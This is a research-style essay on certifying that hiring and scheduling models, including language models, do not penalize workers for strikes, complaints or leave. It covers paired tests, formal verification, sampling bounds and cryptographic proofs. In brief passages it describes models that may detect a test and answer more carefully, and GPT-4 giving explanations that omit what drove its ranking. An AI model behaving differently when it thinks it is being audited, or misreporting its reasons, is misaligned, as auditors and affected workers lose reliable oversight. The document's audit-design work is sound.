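### Audits that vary a protected act

There is far less evidence about protected acts. In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) tested how well GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude matched résumés to job categories. NYU's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* reports that race and gender did not bias the matching, but that employment gaps for maternity or paternity leave did. Claude made the most of these errors, and ChatGPT made them less often.

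The errors included wrongly placing people in categories as well as wrongly leaving them out, so not every error was a penalty. All the models date from 2023. The test is also an imperfect stand-in for protected leave, because a parent who takes statutory leave usually keeps their job and may have no gap on their résumé.

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank two versions of a graduate student's CV for a research job. One version had four extra items connected with disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student association. The researchers used six variants of these items, five naming a particular disability and one referring to disability in general, and ran each comparison ten times.

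GPT-4 should have ranked the CV with the extra disability-related items first every time, but it did so in only 15 of 60 comparisons. It never ranked that CV first when the items mentioned autism, and did so only once in ten comparisons when they mentioned deafness. Extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower the ranking, so the number of items does not explain the result. A version of GPT-4 instructed to avoid bias against disabled people ranked that CV first 37 times. But all 60 comparisons used one person's CV and one job, so they do not show how common the problem was.

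This experiment comes close to testing a protected act, as does Kamruzzaman and Kim's test of candidates who declined to answer a question about disability, but both mainly concern a characteristic. Published language-model tests that vary whether a person has held union office, blown the whistle or made a complaint are hard to find, if any exist. Bashor's law review article *Algorithmic Union Busting* describes AI hiring as unexplored in the union context.

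Gao and colleagues ran more than 336,000 pairs on race alone, compared with 60 comparisons in the disability experiment. Cost probably doesn't explain the gap, since Chupilkin studied 18 models without specific funding. Adding a past strike to that design would only double the applicants from 32 to 64. Regulation may explain part of it. *BiasLab* (2026), which presents a method for measuring bias in language models, notes that New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, covering categories that include sex.

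### What else the changed fact conveys

The fact changed between paired inputs can also carry information unrelated to the protected right. Suppose an applicant was treasurer of a union branch. Holding that office might raise her chance of an interview by four percentage points because it suggests that she can lead, while the union connection lowers it by four. A comparison with someone who held no office would show no effect, despite the penalty for the union connection. The control applicant should instead be treasurer of a similar organization, such as a large choir.

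Listing a union on a résumé might also seem naive or combative, because applicants could easily leave it out. Nüß tested this with 4,531 more applications, most of which included a link to a Twitter account. The accounts shared the same posts about news, hobbies and football, but half of them also shared posts from unions. The union posts reduced interview invitations by 3.4 percentage points, even though some employers presumably never opened the link. Employers were no more likely to ask the union supporters what pay they expected, which is some evidence that fear of higher wage demands did not cause the gap.

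However, auditors should not try to control for every inference. If an employer turns down union members because it expects them to ask for more money, that expectation is part of the penalty for joining a union. Using a control applicant who also seemed likely to demand high pay would hide that part of the penalty.

The wording of paired inputs matters too. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour applicants who trust AI. They had a language model rewrite the introductions of 566 real résumés so that they expressed trust in AI, caution about it or a neutral view, or didn't mention it. The rewrites kept the same facts, approximate length and professional tone, and the researchers showed each screening model every pair in both orders.

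GPT-4o chose the trusting version over the cautious one by a margin of 81 per cent (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons). But it chose the version that didn't mention AI over the cautious one by only 13 per cent, and it chose the neutral version over the one that didn't mention AI by 81 per cent. GPT-4o was therefore mostly rewarding candidates who mentioned AI without expressing caution, whether or not they said they trusted it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose the version that didn't mention AI over the cautious one by 62 per cent, which looks much more like a penalty for caution. The researchers could not have told these patterns apart without the version that didn't mention AI.

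### A pair for a strike

Suppose the platform replaces its formula with a language model that reads a short note about each rider and answers "yes" or "no" to early booking. Every note about Ana begins, "Ana has delivered for the platform for two years. She cancelled one shift late in February." The auditor then adds one of two sentences.

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Strike | She missed two booked shifts in March because she joined a two-day strike for better pay. |
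| Control | She missed two booked shifts in March because she joined a two-day tour with her choir. |

Both sentences have 16 words and describe the same absence. Each gives a voluntary group activity as the reason, without praise or criticism. The strike sentence omits "lawful", which would have no counterpart in the control and might hint at the test's purpose.

This pair measures whether the model treats a strike worse than another absence, which is too narrow for a rule like the one the Bologna court applied. The platform may penalize riders who skip work to sing, so a model that treats strikers equally badly would still penalize them for striking. The auditor needs a third version in which Ana works: "She worked all her booked shifts in March, including the two on the month's second weekend."

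Suppose the auditor writes all three versions for 1,000 different riders and gets these results.

| Version | Riders refused early booking |
|---|---|
| Worked | 180 |
| Choir tour | 270 |
| Strike | 300 |

The strike and choir versions differ by only three percentage points, but the full penalty for striking is 12 points. The missed shifts account for the other nine. They are a trace of the strike, like the trace that made Ana lose her priority under the formula.

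The auditor should use several control activities, because the model may react unusually to any one of them, such as singing in a choir. She should also run some notes twice without changing anything, to measure how often the answer varies by chance. Other pairs should differ in something that ought to matter, such as one late cancellation versus six, because otherwise a model that approved everyone would pass. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses pairs with a known right answer to test whether a model judges qualifications correctly as well as fairly.

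### How the set-up changes the result

A model may recognize a test, just as an employer may. Nüß sent each employer only one application in the Twitter experiment because two similar ones with social media links would have looked suspicious. In the disability study, Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 two identical CVs as a check, and it often pointed out that they were identical. A model that sees two notes about Ana that differ only in the strike could easily infer what the auditor is testing and answer more carefully than usual.

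Showing each note in a separate session makes this less likely, but it can also change the result. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a study in which models favoured women when choosing between a man and a woman, but rated them nearly equally when given one résumé at a time. If the platform ranks riders side by side, the auditor should test the model that way too. The auditor can disguise the comparison by placing Ana's note among notes about different riders.

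The wording of a job advertisement can reverse the direction of a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, but that coded language about cultural fit disadvantaged these candidates. An advertisement that asks for loyalty might similarly affect how a model treats someone who has gone on strike, though this needs testing.

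In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) tested the effect of pressure from the employer without comparing applicants. They asked 18 models to choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under US federal employment law. Nine attorneys reviewed the list. Three of them reviewed each unlawful question, and at least two of the three agreed with its label in 48 of 50 cases. Most disagreements were about whether asking the question was itself a violation or only evidence of an intent to discriminate.

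Answers to some of the unlawful questions would reveal protected acts. One asks, "Have you ever filed for workers' compensation?" Another asks whether the applicant needed accommodations in an earlier job. A model that picks these questions helps employers collect information they could later hold against the applicant.

Choosing at random would make 25 per cent of the selected questions unlawful. When the models had information only about the job, the share was never above 6.6 per cent. The researchers then added a company policy or a memo that called for questions about personal matters. The table compares one of the models with human resources professionals who did the same task.

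| | Job duties only | With the company policy | With the policy and detailed legal instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 1.2% | 11.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 63.4% | 2.3%* |

\*Average over the company policy and a similar memo from an insurer.

Nine of the 18 models chose a larger share of unlawful questions than the professionals did under the company policy. Newer models often did better. With the insurer's memo, unlawful questions made up 41.7 per cent of GPT-4o mini's choices but only 0.6 per cent of GPT-5.4's. Models that behaved well without pressure did not reliably behave well under it, as Gemini's results show. An auditor therefore needs to test a model with the prompt the company actually uses, because a neutral prompt reveals little about how the model will behave when the company's instructions complain about absences or "disloyal" staff.

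Whoever certifies a model also needs to know its settings. Gao, Nghiem, Mao and their respective colleagues all ran their main tests with extended reasoning switched off where it was available, so their results may not apply to an employer who leaves it on. A hiring system may also contain several models. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tested a system that retrieved suitable résumés and then summarized them, and found that most of the bias came from the retrieval step, so a test of the summaries alone would have missed most of it.

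### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Employers can ask a language model to explain its decision, but the explanation may omit the fact that changed the result. In the disability study, GPT-4 criticized the CV that mentioned autism for "less emphasis on leadership roles", although that CV had an extra leadership award. It described other versions as having a narrower research focus, even though both CVs listed the same research. In one check with identical CVs, GPT-4 called one the better fit while acknowledging that they were identical.

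Glazko and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list each candidate's strengths and weaknesses only after it had ranked the candidates, so the list could not have determined the ranking. Some explanations described disability advocacy as a distraction from technical work. Others would look neutral to anyone who had not seen the second CV.

Asking a model about its general views is no substitute for a paired-input test. When *BiasLab* asked ten models directly, the models indicated that people with employment gaps perform as well as others. The same models might still rate a résumé with a gap differently from an otherwise identical one without it.

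A false explanation can still be useful evidence, because paired applications may help a worker show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. Suppose the platform's model refuses Ana early booking and cites her limited availability. The auditor can increase her availability in the note and leave in the mention of the strike. If the model still refuses her, but accepts her with her original availability when the note omits the strike, limited availability does not explain the refusal.

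## What a certificate can establish, and how it can fail

A certificate is a claim about a model, together with the evidence and assumptions behind it, a limit on the error, and the period for which the claim holds. The claim has to cover people the auditor never tested, whereas a paired-input test covers only the pairs she tried. She can support the claim with a mathematical proof, which covers every possible input but so far works only for fairly small models, or with random sampling, which works on any model but cannot rule out every error.

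### Proving that no pair fails

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a program behaves in a stated way on every possible input. For fairness, the property is usually that no two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute lead to different decisions. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) describes a tool that checks this for neural networks. It makes two copies of the network and uses a solver, a program that either finds values that meet a list of conditions or proves that none exist. The conditions are that the two copies' inputs differ only in the protected attribute and that the copies reach opposite decisions. Any values the solver finds describe two people whom the network treats differently, and a proof that none exist shows that the network is fair in this sense.

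This is hard because each neuron in these networks outputs either zero or a positive number, and the solver may have to consider both, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Fairify divides the possible inputs into regions and removes the neurons that always output zero within a region. Biswas and Rajan tried it on 25 networks of 10 to 318 neurons, trained on bank marketing, credit and income data. The solver settled only one network in 30 hours without these steps, but settled 19 in 30 minutes each with them. All 19 treated some pair differently. One such pair shows that a network is unfair, but a proof of fairness has to cover every region, and Fairify did not complete such a proof for any whole network.

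The delivery platform's original formula would pass this check. It has no input for strikes, so two riders' inputs can't differ only in whether the rider went on strike. To catch a trace of the strike in the other inputs, the auditor has to change the conditions so that the second rider's inputs include the changes a strike causes. If the second rider must have two more late cancellations than the first, the solver will find Ana's case, in which she scores 95 with one late cancellation and 85 with three.

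Now suppose the platform ignores late cancellations on the two strike dates. Let C be a rider's total and K the number on those dates:

Score = 100 − 5 × (C − K)

Missing shifts because of the strike adds the same number to C and K, so it cannot change any rider's score, however many shifts they missed. The formula is simple enough that the auditor can verify this without a solver.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) verified networks of up to 10,000 hidden neurons by tracking ranges of values instead of exact ones. Its example is a small hiring network that uses gender, an interview score from 1 to 5 and up to 5 years of experience, which makes 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same record. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the network's output lies between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. Any output above zero means acceptance, so the woman and the man in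 each of these 12 pairs are both accepted, and the method has certified 40 per cent of the inputs. It then splits the remaining inputs into smaller regions and tries again.

The method found bad pairs in all 32 networks that Kim and colleagues tested, but it also measured how much of each network it could prove fair.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
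| Predicting reoffending | 6 | 10,000 | 97.59% | 2.40% | 0% |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 300 | 87.03% | 0% | 12.96% |
| Predicting income | 13 | 128 | 19.12% | 0% | 80.87% |

The number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest network was among the easiest to settle, probably because it had only six inputs. The zeros for unfairness are also misleading, because the method counts a region as unfair only if every pair in it gets different decisions. It found 71,012 pairs with different decisions in the income network. The percentages are shares of possible inputs, so an input that matches no real person counts as much as a common one unless the auditor supplies realistic weights.

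Many scores come from tree ensembles, which add up or average the results of many decision trees. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) argue that researchers should study fairness in these as well as in neural networks, because data about individuals usually come in tables, which tree ensembles handle well. Tree ensembles are also easier to verify, because their thresholds divide the inputs into a finite number of boxes, and everyone in the same box gets the same score. Zhao and colleagues compare boxes to calculate lower and upper limits on the share of inputs treated unfairly. An auditor can stop the calculation at any time and use the limits reached so far. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of regions where changing a protected attribute moves the score by more than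 a chosen amount, with a stated error and confidence. They tested their method on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees.

Zhao and colleagues include a common refinement, the option to exclude decisions in which the model has low confidence, partly because organizations often don't act on those. Using this option would be dangerous in a retaliation audit, because low confidence usually means that a person is close to the threshold, and the riders who lose early booking because of a strike are the ones who were close to it.

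If verification finds a bad pair, the company can repair the network. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights so that the network provably gives the same decision to everyone similar to the people in a chosen repair set. On average, the repair also removed about 96 per cent of the unfairness across the full datasets, but the proof does not cover that wider improvement. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead starts training from networks that Fairify has already proved fair for every input. None of these papers verifies a language model, so an auditor has to rely on sampling when a platform uses one.

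### How much a clean test can miss

Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 pairs at random and no decision changes. If the true rate of change were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent, but the platform could still be changing 1,000 decisions in every million. After n pairs without a change, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million pairs. One changed decision among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

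*Lumos* (2025) uses sampling limits of this kind to certify properties of systems built on language models, including counterfactual bias. Its examples specify 1,000 samples for a certificate about medical questions and 200 for one about the safety of a model that reads images. Even if all 200 samples pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is at least 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 failures per million.

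The limit applies to the whole population that the auditor sampled, and the people who use a right may differ from the rest of it. On the platform with 10,000 riders, 100 of whom have complained of discrimination, a limit of 0.1 per cent allows ten affected riders. If all ten are complainants, the model penalizes one complainant in ten. The auditor can avoid this problem by testing the 100 complainants' own records. If none of their decisions changes, she knows that the model penalizes none of those 100, but the limit for future complainants who resemble them is still about 3 per cent.

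### Why finding no effect is not enough

Audits often compare averages and report no statistically significant difference. Suppose an auditor compares 200 strikers with 200 similar riders who worked, and finds that the platform refused early booking to 44 of the strikers and 36 of the others. The gap is four percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −4 to 12. It isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a penalty almost as large as the 12 points that the original formula imposed on 1,000 strikers. A smaller audit would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, so a company that wants a clean report has a reason to commission a small audit.

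An equivalence test removes this advantage. Before looking at the data, the auditor states a margin, the largest gap she will treat as negligible. She then assumes that the true gap is at least that large and issues the certificate only if the data rule that out. At the usual 5 per cent level, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval must lie within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval here runs from about −3 to 11 points, so the audit fails with a margin of one point and would fail even with a margin of ten.

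Passing can require a lot of data. With separate groups and a refusal rate of 18 per cent, a one-percentage-point margin requires about 8,000 riders in each group, even if the observed gap is zero. With paired inputs, only about 1,100 pairs are needed if 4 per cent of them get different answers, half in each direction.

But that model would pass even though it refuses 2 per cent of riders only in the version that mentions the strike. Unless those refusals are random, helping an equal number of other riders does not excuse them, so a certificate about a protected act should limit the rate of harmful changes as well as the average gap. The margin is a policy choice with little basis in retaliation law, which gives a claim to each person punished and does not allow a set number of violations.

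### Auditing the wrong people or the wrong answers

Even a valid test can mislead if the test population differs from the people the model will be used on. Suppose the auditor checks the original formula on 3,000 new riders who have not yet cancelled late. Adding two strike cancellations lowers each rider's score from 100 to 90, as it does for Cleo, and they all still book first. The 0.1 per cent limit is correct for new riders, but the auditor cannot apply it to riders like Ana.

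A company can also recognize the auditor's queries and give better answers to those. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies an owner who falsifies some answers to hide a gap between groups. The auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers. Each query contains one person from each group, and the owner reveals only how the decisions compare, which makes it harder for the auditor to copy the model. To resist false answers, the auditor replaces each query with many similar ones drawn at random and accepts the most common answer. If each answer had an independent 40 per cent chance of being false, the majority of 101 answers would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

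In an experiment on reoffending data, an owner who could attack each answer with a probability of 40 per cent raised this audit's average error only from 0.019 to 0.021, and never concealed the unfairness in five runs. When an audit first tried to reconstruct the model, its error rose from 0 to 0.074, and the owner concealed the unfairness 20 per cent of the time.

The method works only if the owner falsifies fewer than half the answers on average. It therefore does not cover a platform that answers every audit query with a clean model and uses another for real riders. It also measures gaps between groups, so it could show that strikers do worse than other riders without showing that the strike is the reason.

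### Proving which model made the decision

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses two cryptographic tools to try to prevent a company from using different models for different people. The first is a commitment, a short string calculated from a model's weights. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the company cannot later produce different weights that match it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider verify that a statement about the hidden weights is true without seeing them. Each customer receives a personal certificate and a proof that the company calculated it from the committed model. On German credit data, the proof took 1.17 minutes to produce on average and was only 43.5 kilobytes. The paper relies on earlier work to implement the commitment.

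The personal certificate is a distance. It guarantees that the decision would stay the same if the customer's protected attributes took any value and their other inputs moved by no more than that distance. Under the platform's original formula, Ana has three cancellations and would book first with two, so her distance would be just under one cancellation. Ben has six, so his would be just under four. His certificate would prove that the strike's two cancellations did not decide his refusal. Ana's would not prove that they decided hers, because anyone near the threshold gets a short distance, even from a model that penalizes nobody for striking.

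These proofs were very slow at first. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that FairProof handled a network with only 130 parameters, while its own system produced a proof for one with 47 million in 343 seconds. FairZK is faster because it proves something weaker. It proves an upper limit on the gap between two groups' average results, using the model's weights and summary figures about how the groups' inputs differ. For strikers, somebody would first have to compile those figures.

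A proof about the committed model is useful only if the company keeps using that model. The system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) guarantees that the committed model answers the vast majority of customers' queries, even if the company is dishonest. This is a strong guarantee about the platform as a whole, but the platform could still punish a few complainants by answering their queries some other way. A proof about the calculation also doesn't show that the inputs were true. If the platform wrongly records Ana's strike cancellations as ordinary ones, the committed model will refuse her even though the calculation is correct.

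A decision log is a simpler protection. For each decision, the platform stores the model version, the exact inputs, the settings, the result and any change a manager made. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to the log so that it cannot change entries later without detection. An auditor picks entries at random and reruns them. If the platform used a different model for 1 per cent of decisions, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those decisions. Riders such as Ana should get copies of their own entries, because only they can confirm that the log shows the refusals they received and the shifts they missed. With a language model, the log must also include the full prompt and any random seed, and even then a rerun may not give the same answer.

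### When a certificate should expire

A certificate describes a model at one point in time, and companies retrain models often. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) works out which updates an owner can make without changing the property that the auditor measured, and suggests continuous monitoring for language models. It studies a gap between groups. Keeping that gap unchanged isn't enough for a protected act, because an update could still move the penalty from one set of strikers to another.

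It is safer to repeat the paired tests after every update, because a clean result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Hiring audits have found that later models reversed the direction of an earlier model's racial bias. The repeated tests should include some old pairs, to show what the update changed, and some new ones, in case the company has trained the model on the old pairs.

A change in the input data can also make a certificate obsolete, even if the model stays the same. If the platform's app starts recording a shift missed because of a strike as a "no-show" instead of a late cancellation, a formula that counts no-shows will begin to penalize strikers.

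### A specimen certificate

The following certificate is for the delivery platform after it starts ignoring late cancellations on the strike dates. The auditor drew 3,000 decisions at random from the log, reran the formula and compared the date of every cancellation with the shift schedule. She found no errors.

| Line | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Joining the two-day strike in March | Assumed: no court has ruled that the law protects this strike |
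| Decision | Refusing early booking to riders who score below 90 on 100 − 5 × (C − K) | Estimated: all 3,000 sampled decisions matched the rerun |
| Comparison | A normal week in which the rider works every booked shift | Assumed |
| Forbidden paths | Every path from the strike to the score | Assumed: this is a legal judgment |
| Route 1, the act as an input | No input records who went on strike | Proved from the code |
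| Route 2, proxies | The formula uses only late cancellations outside the strike dates | Proved from the code; assumed that these may count |
| Route 3, traces | Cancellations on the strike dates do not change the score | Proved for the formula; estimated for the records |
| Route 4, biased ratings | A manager set the weight of 5 by hand and used no ratings | Assumed from the platform's documents |
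| Route 5, withheld data | The formula uses no optional data | Proved from the code |
| Causal assumptions | The strike did not cause late cancellations on other dates | Assumed |
| Error bound | At most 0.1% of logged decisions used the wrong formula or a wrong date, with 95% confidence | Estimated |
| Excluded cases | Other strikes, complaints and leave; managers' decisions about pay, shifts or dismissal | Not covered |
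| Expiry | After 12 months, or at once if the formula, threshold, inputs or logging change | Assumed: nothing else relevant changes sooner |

Under this formula, Ana scores 95, Ben 80 and Cleo 100, the same scores they would have had without the strike. The certificate doesn't entitle Ben to early booking, and it would support the platform's same-action defence against him.

The causal assumption is the most vulnerable line. Riders may have cancelled shifts on the day before the strike to organize it, and those cancellations still count. With one such cancellation Ana would score 90 and keep her priority, but a second would lower her score to 85 and she would lose it. Examining the formula more closely can't settle whether the assumption holds, so the auditor has to compare strikers' records around the strike with those of riders who worked, and ask how strong an unmeasured cause would have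 to be to change the conclusion.

The fourth route also depends on trust. If the platform had trained the weight on biased ratings, and strikers happened to have more ordinary cancellations than other riders, training could have made the weight too large. A commitment to the formula, published before the strike, would support the platform's account, but ratings from earlier strikes could still have influenced the weight.

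If the platform used a language model instead, the auditor could read the prompt to confirm that it did not mention the strike, but most of the proved entries would become estimates. The model that read notes about riders in the earlier test could not get this certificate, because it refused far more riders in the strike version than in the version where they worked.

### Who should hold the list

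The auditor used the code, the strike dates and the log to fill in every proved and estimated line of the specimen certificate, without knowing who went on strike. An audit should start with tests with invented riders, formal verification and reruns with the strike dates removed, because none of these requires a list of strikers.

The auditor needs the names of some strikers, though not necessarily all, to find out what else a strike changed in riders' records. If the strike left an unexpected trace in one in ten strikers' records, a random sample of 30 strikers would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one example. The auditor would need more names to measure the size of the effect. Without names, complaints are harder to audit than strikes because they don't all happen on the same date.

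Deleting a list of names may not protect people if a model has already trained on it. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trained model has memorized the labels in its training data. Another model, such as an earlier version, generates plausible substitute labels, and an attacking program tries to tell the real labels from the substitutes. If the program succeeds more often than chance and the substitutes are realistic, the model has leaked private information. The approach extends to protected attributes, so an auditor could use it on a model trained with a record of who went on strike. A failed attack is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a better attacker might succeed.

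Most of the cryptographic systems described above protect the company's secrets but not the workers'. In FairProof, for example, customers send their data to the company, which hides its model's weights. The encrypted protocols that Kilbertus describes protect both sides. They cover fairness checks, model training, and later checks that a particular decision came from the certified model.

The employer is the worst party to keep a new list of who has exercised these rights, although it already has one for family leave. A union often knows who went on strike and has a reason to protect them, but it may not know about strikers who aren't members. The platform may also distrust figures from its opponent in a dispute. A regulator has the complaints people filed with it, but not those they made aloud to a supervisor. An outside auditor can collect those in confidence, though people who fear retaliation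 may not come forward. If the platform pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to keep it satisfied.

For strikes, it is probably best for the union to keep the names and the platform to keep the scores, with an encrypted calculation that reveals only the totals to an auditor both sides accept. For complaints, it would be safer for a regulator or a court-appointed expert to hold the names, use them for a single audit and then delete them. Either holder should refuse to publish results for very small groups.
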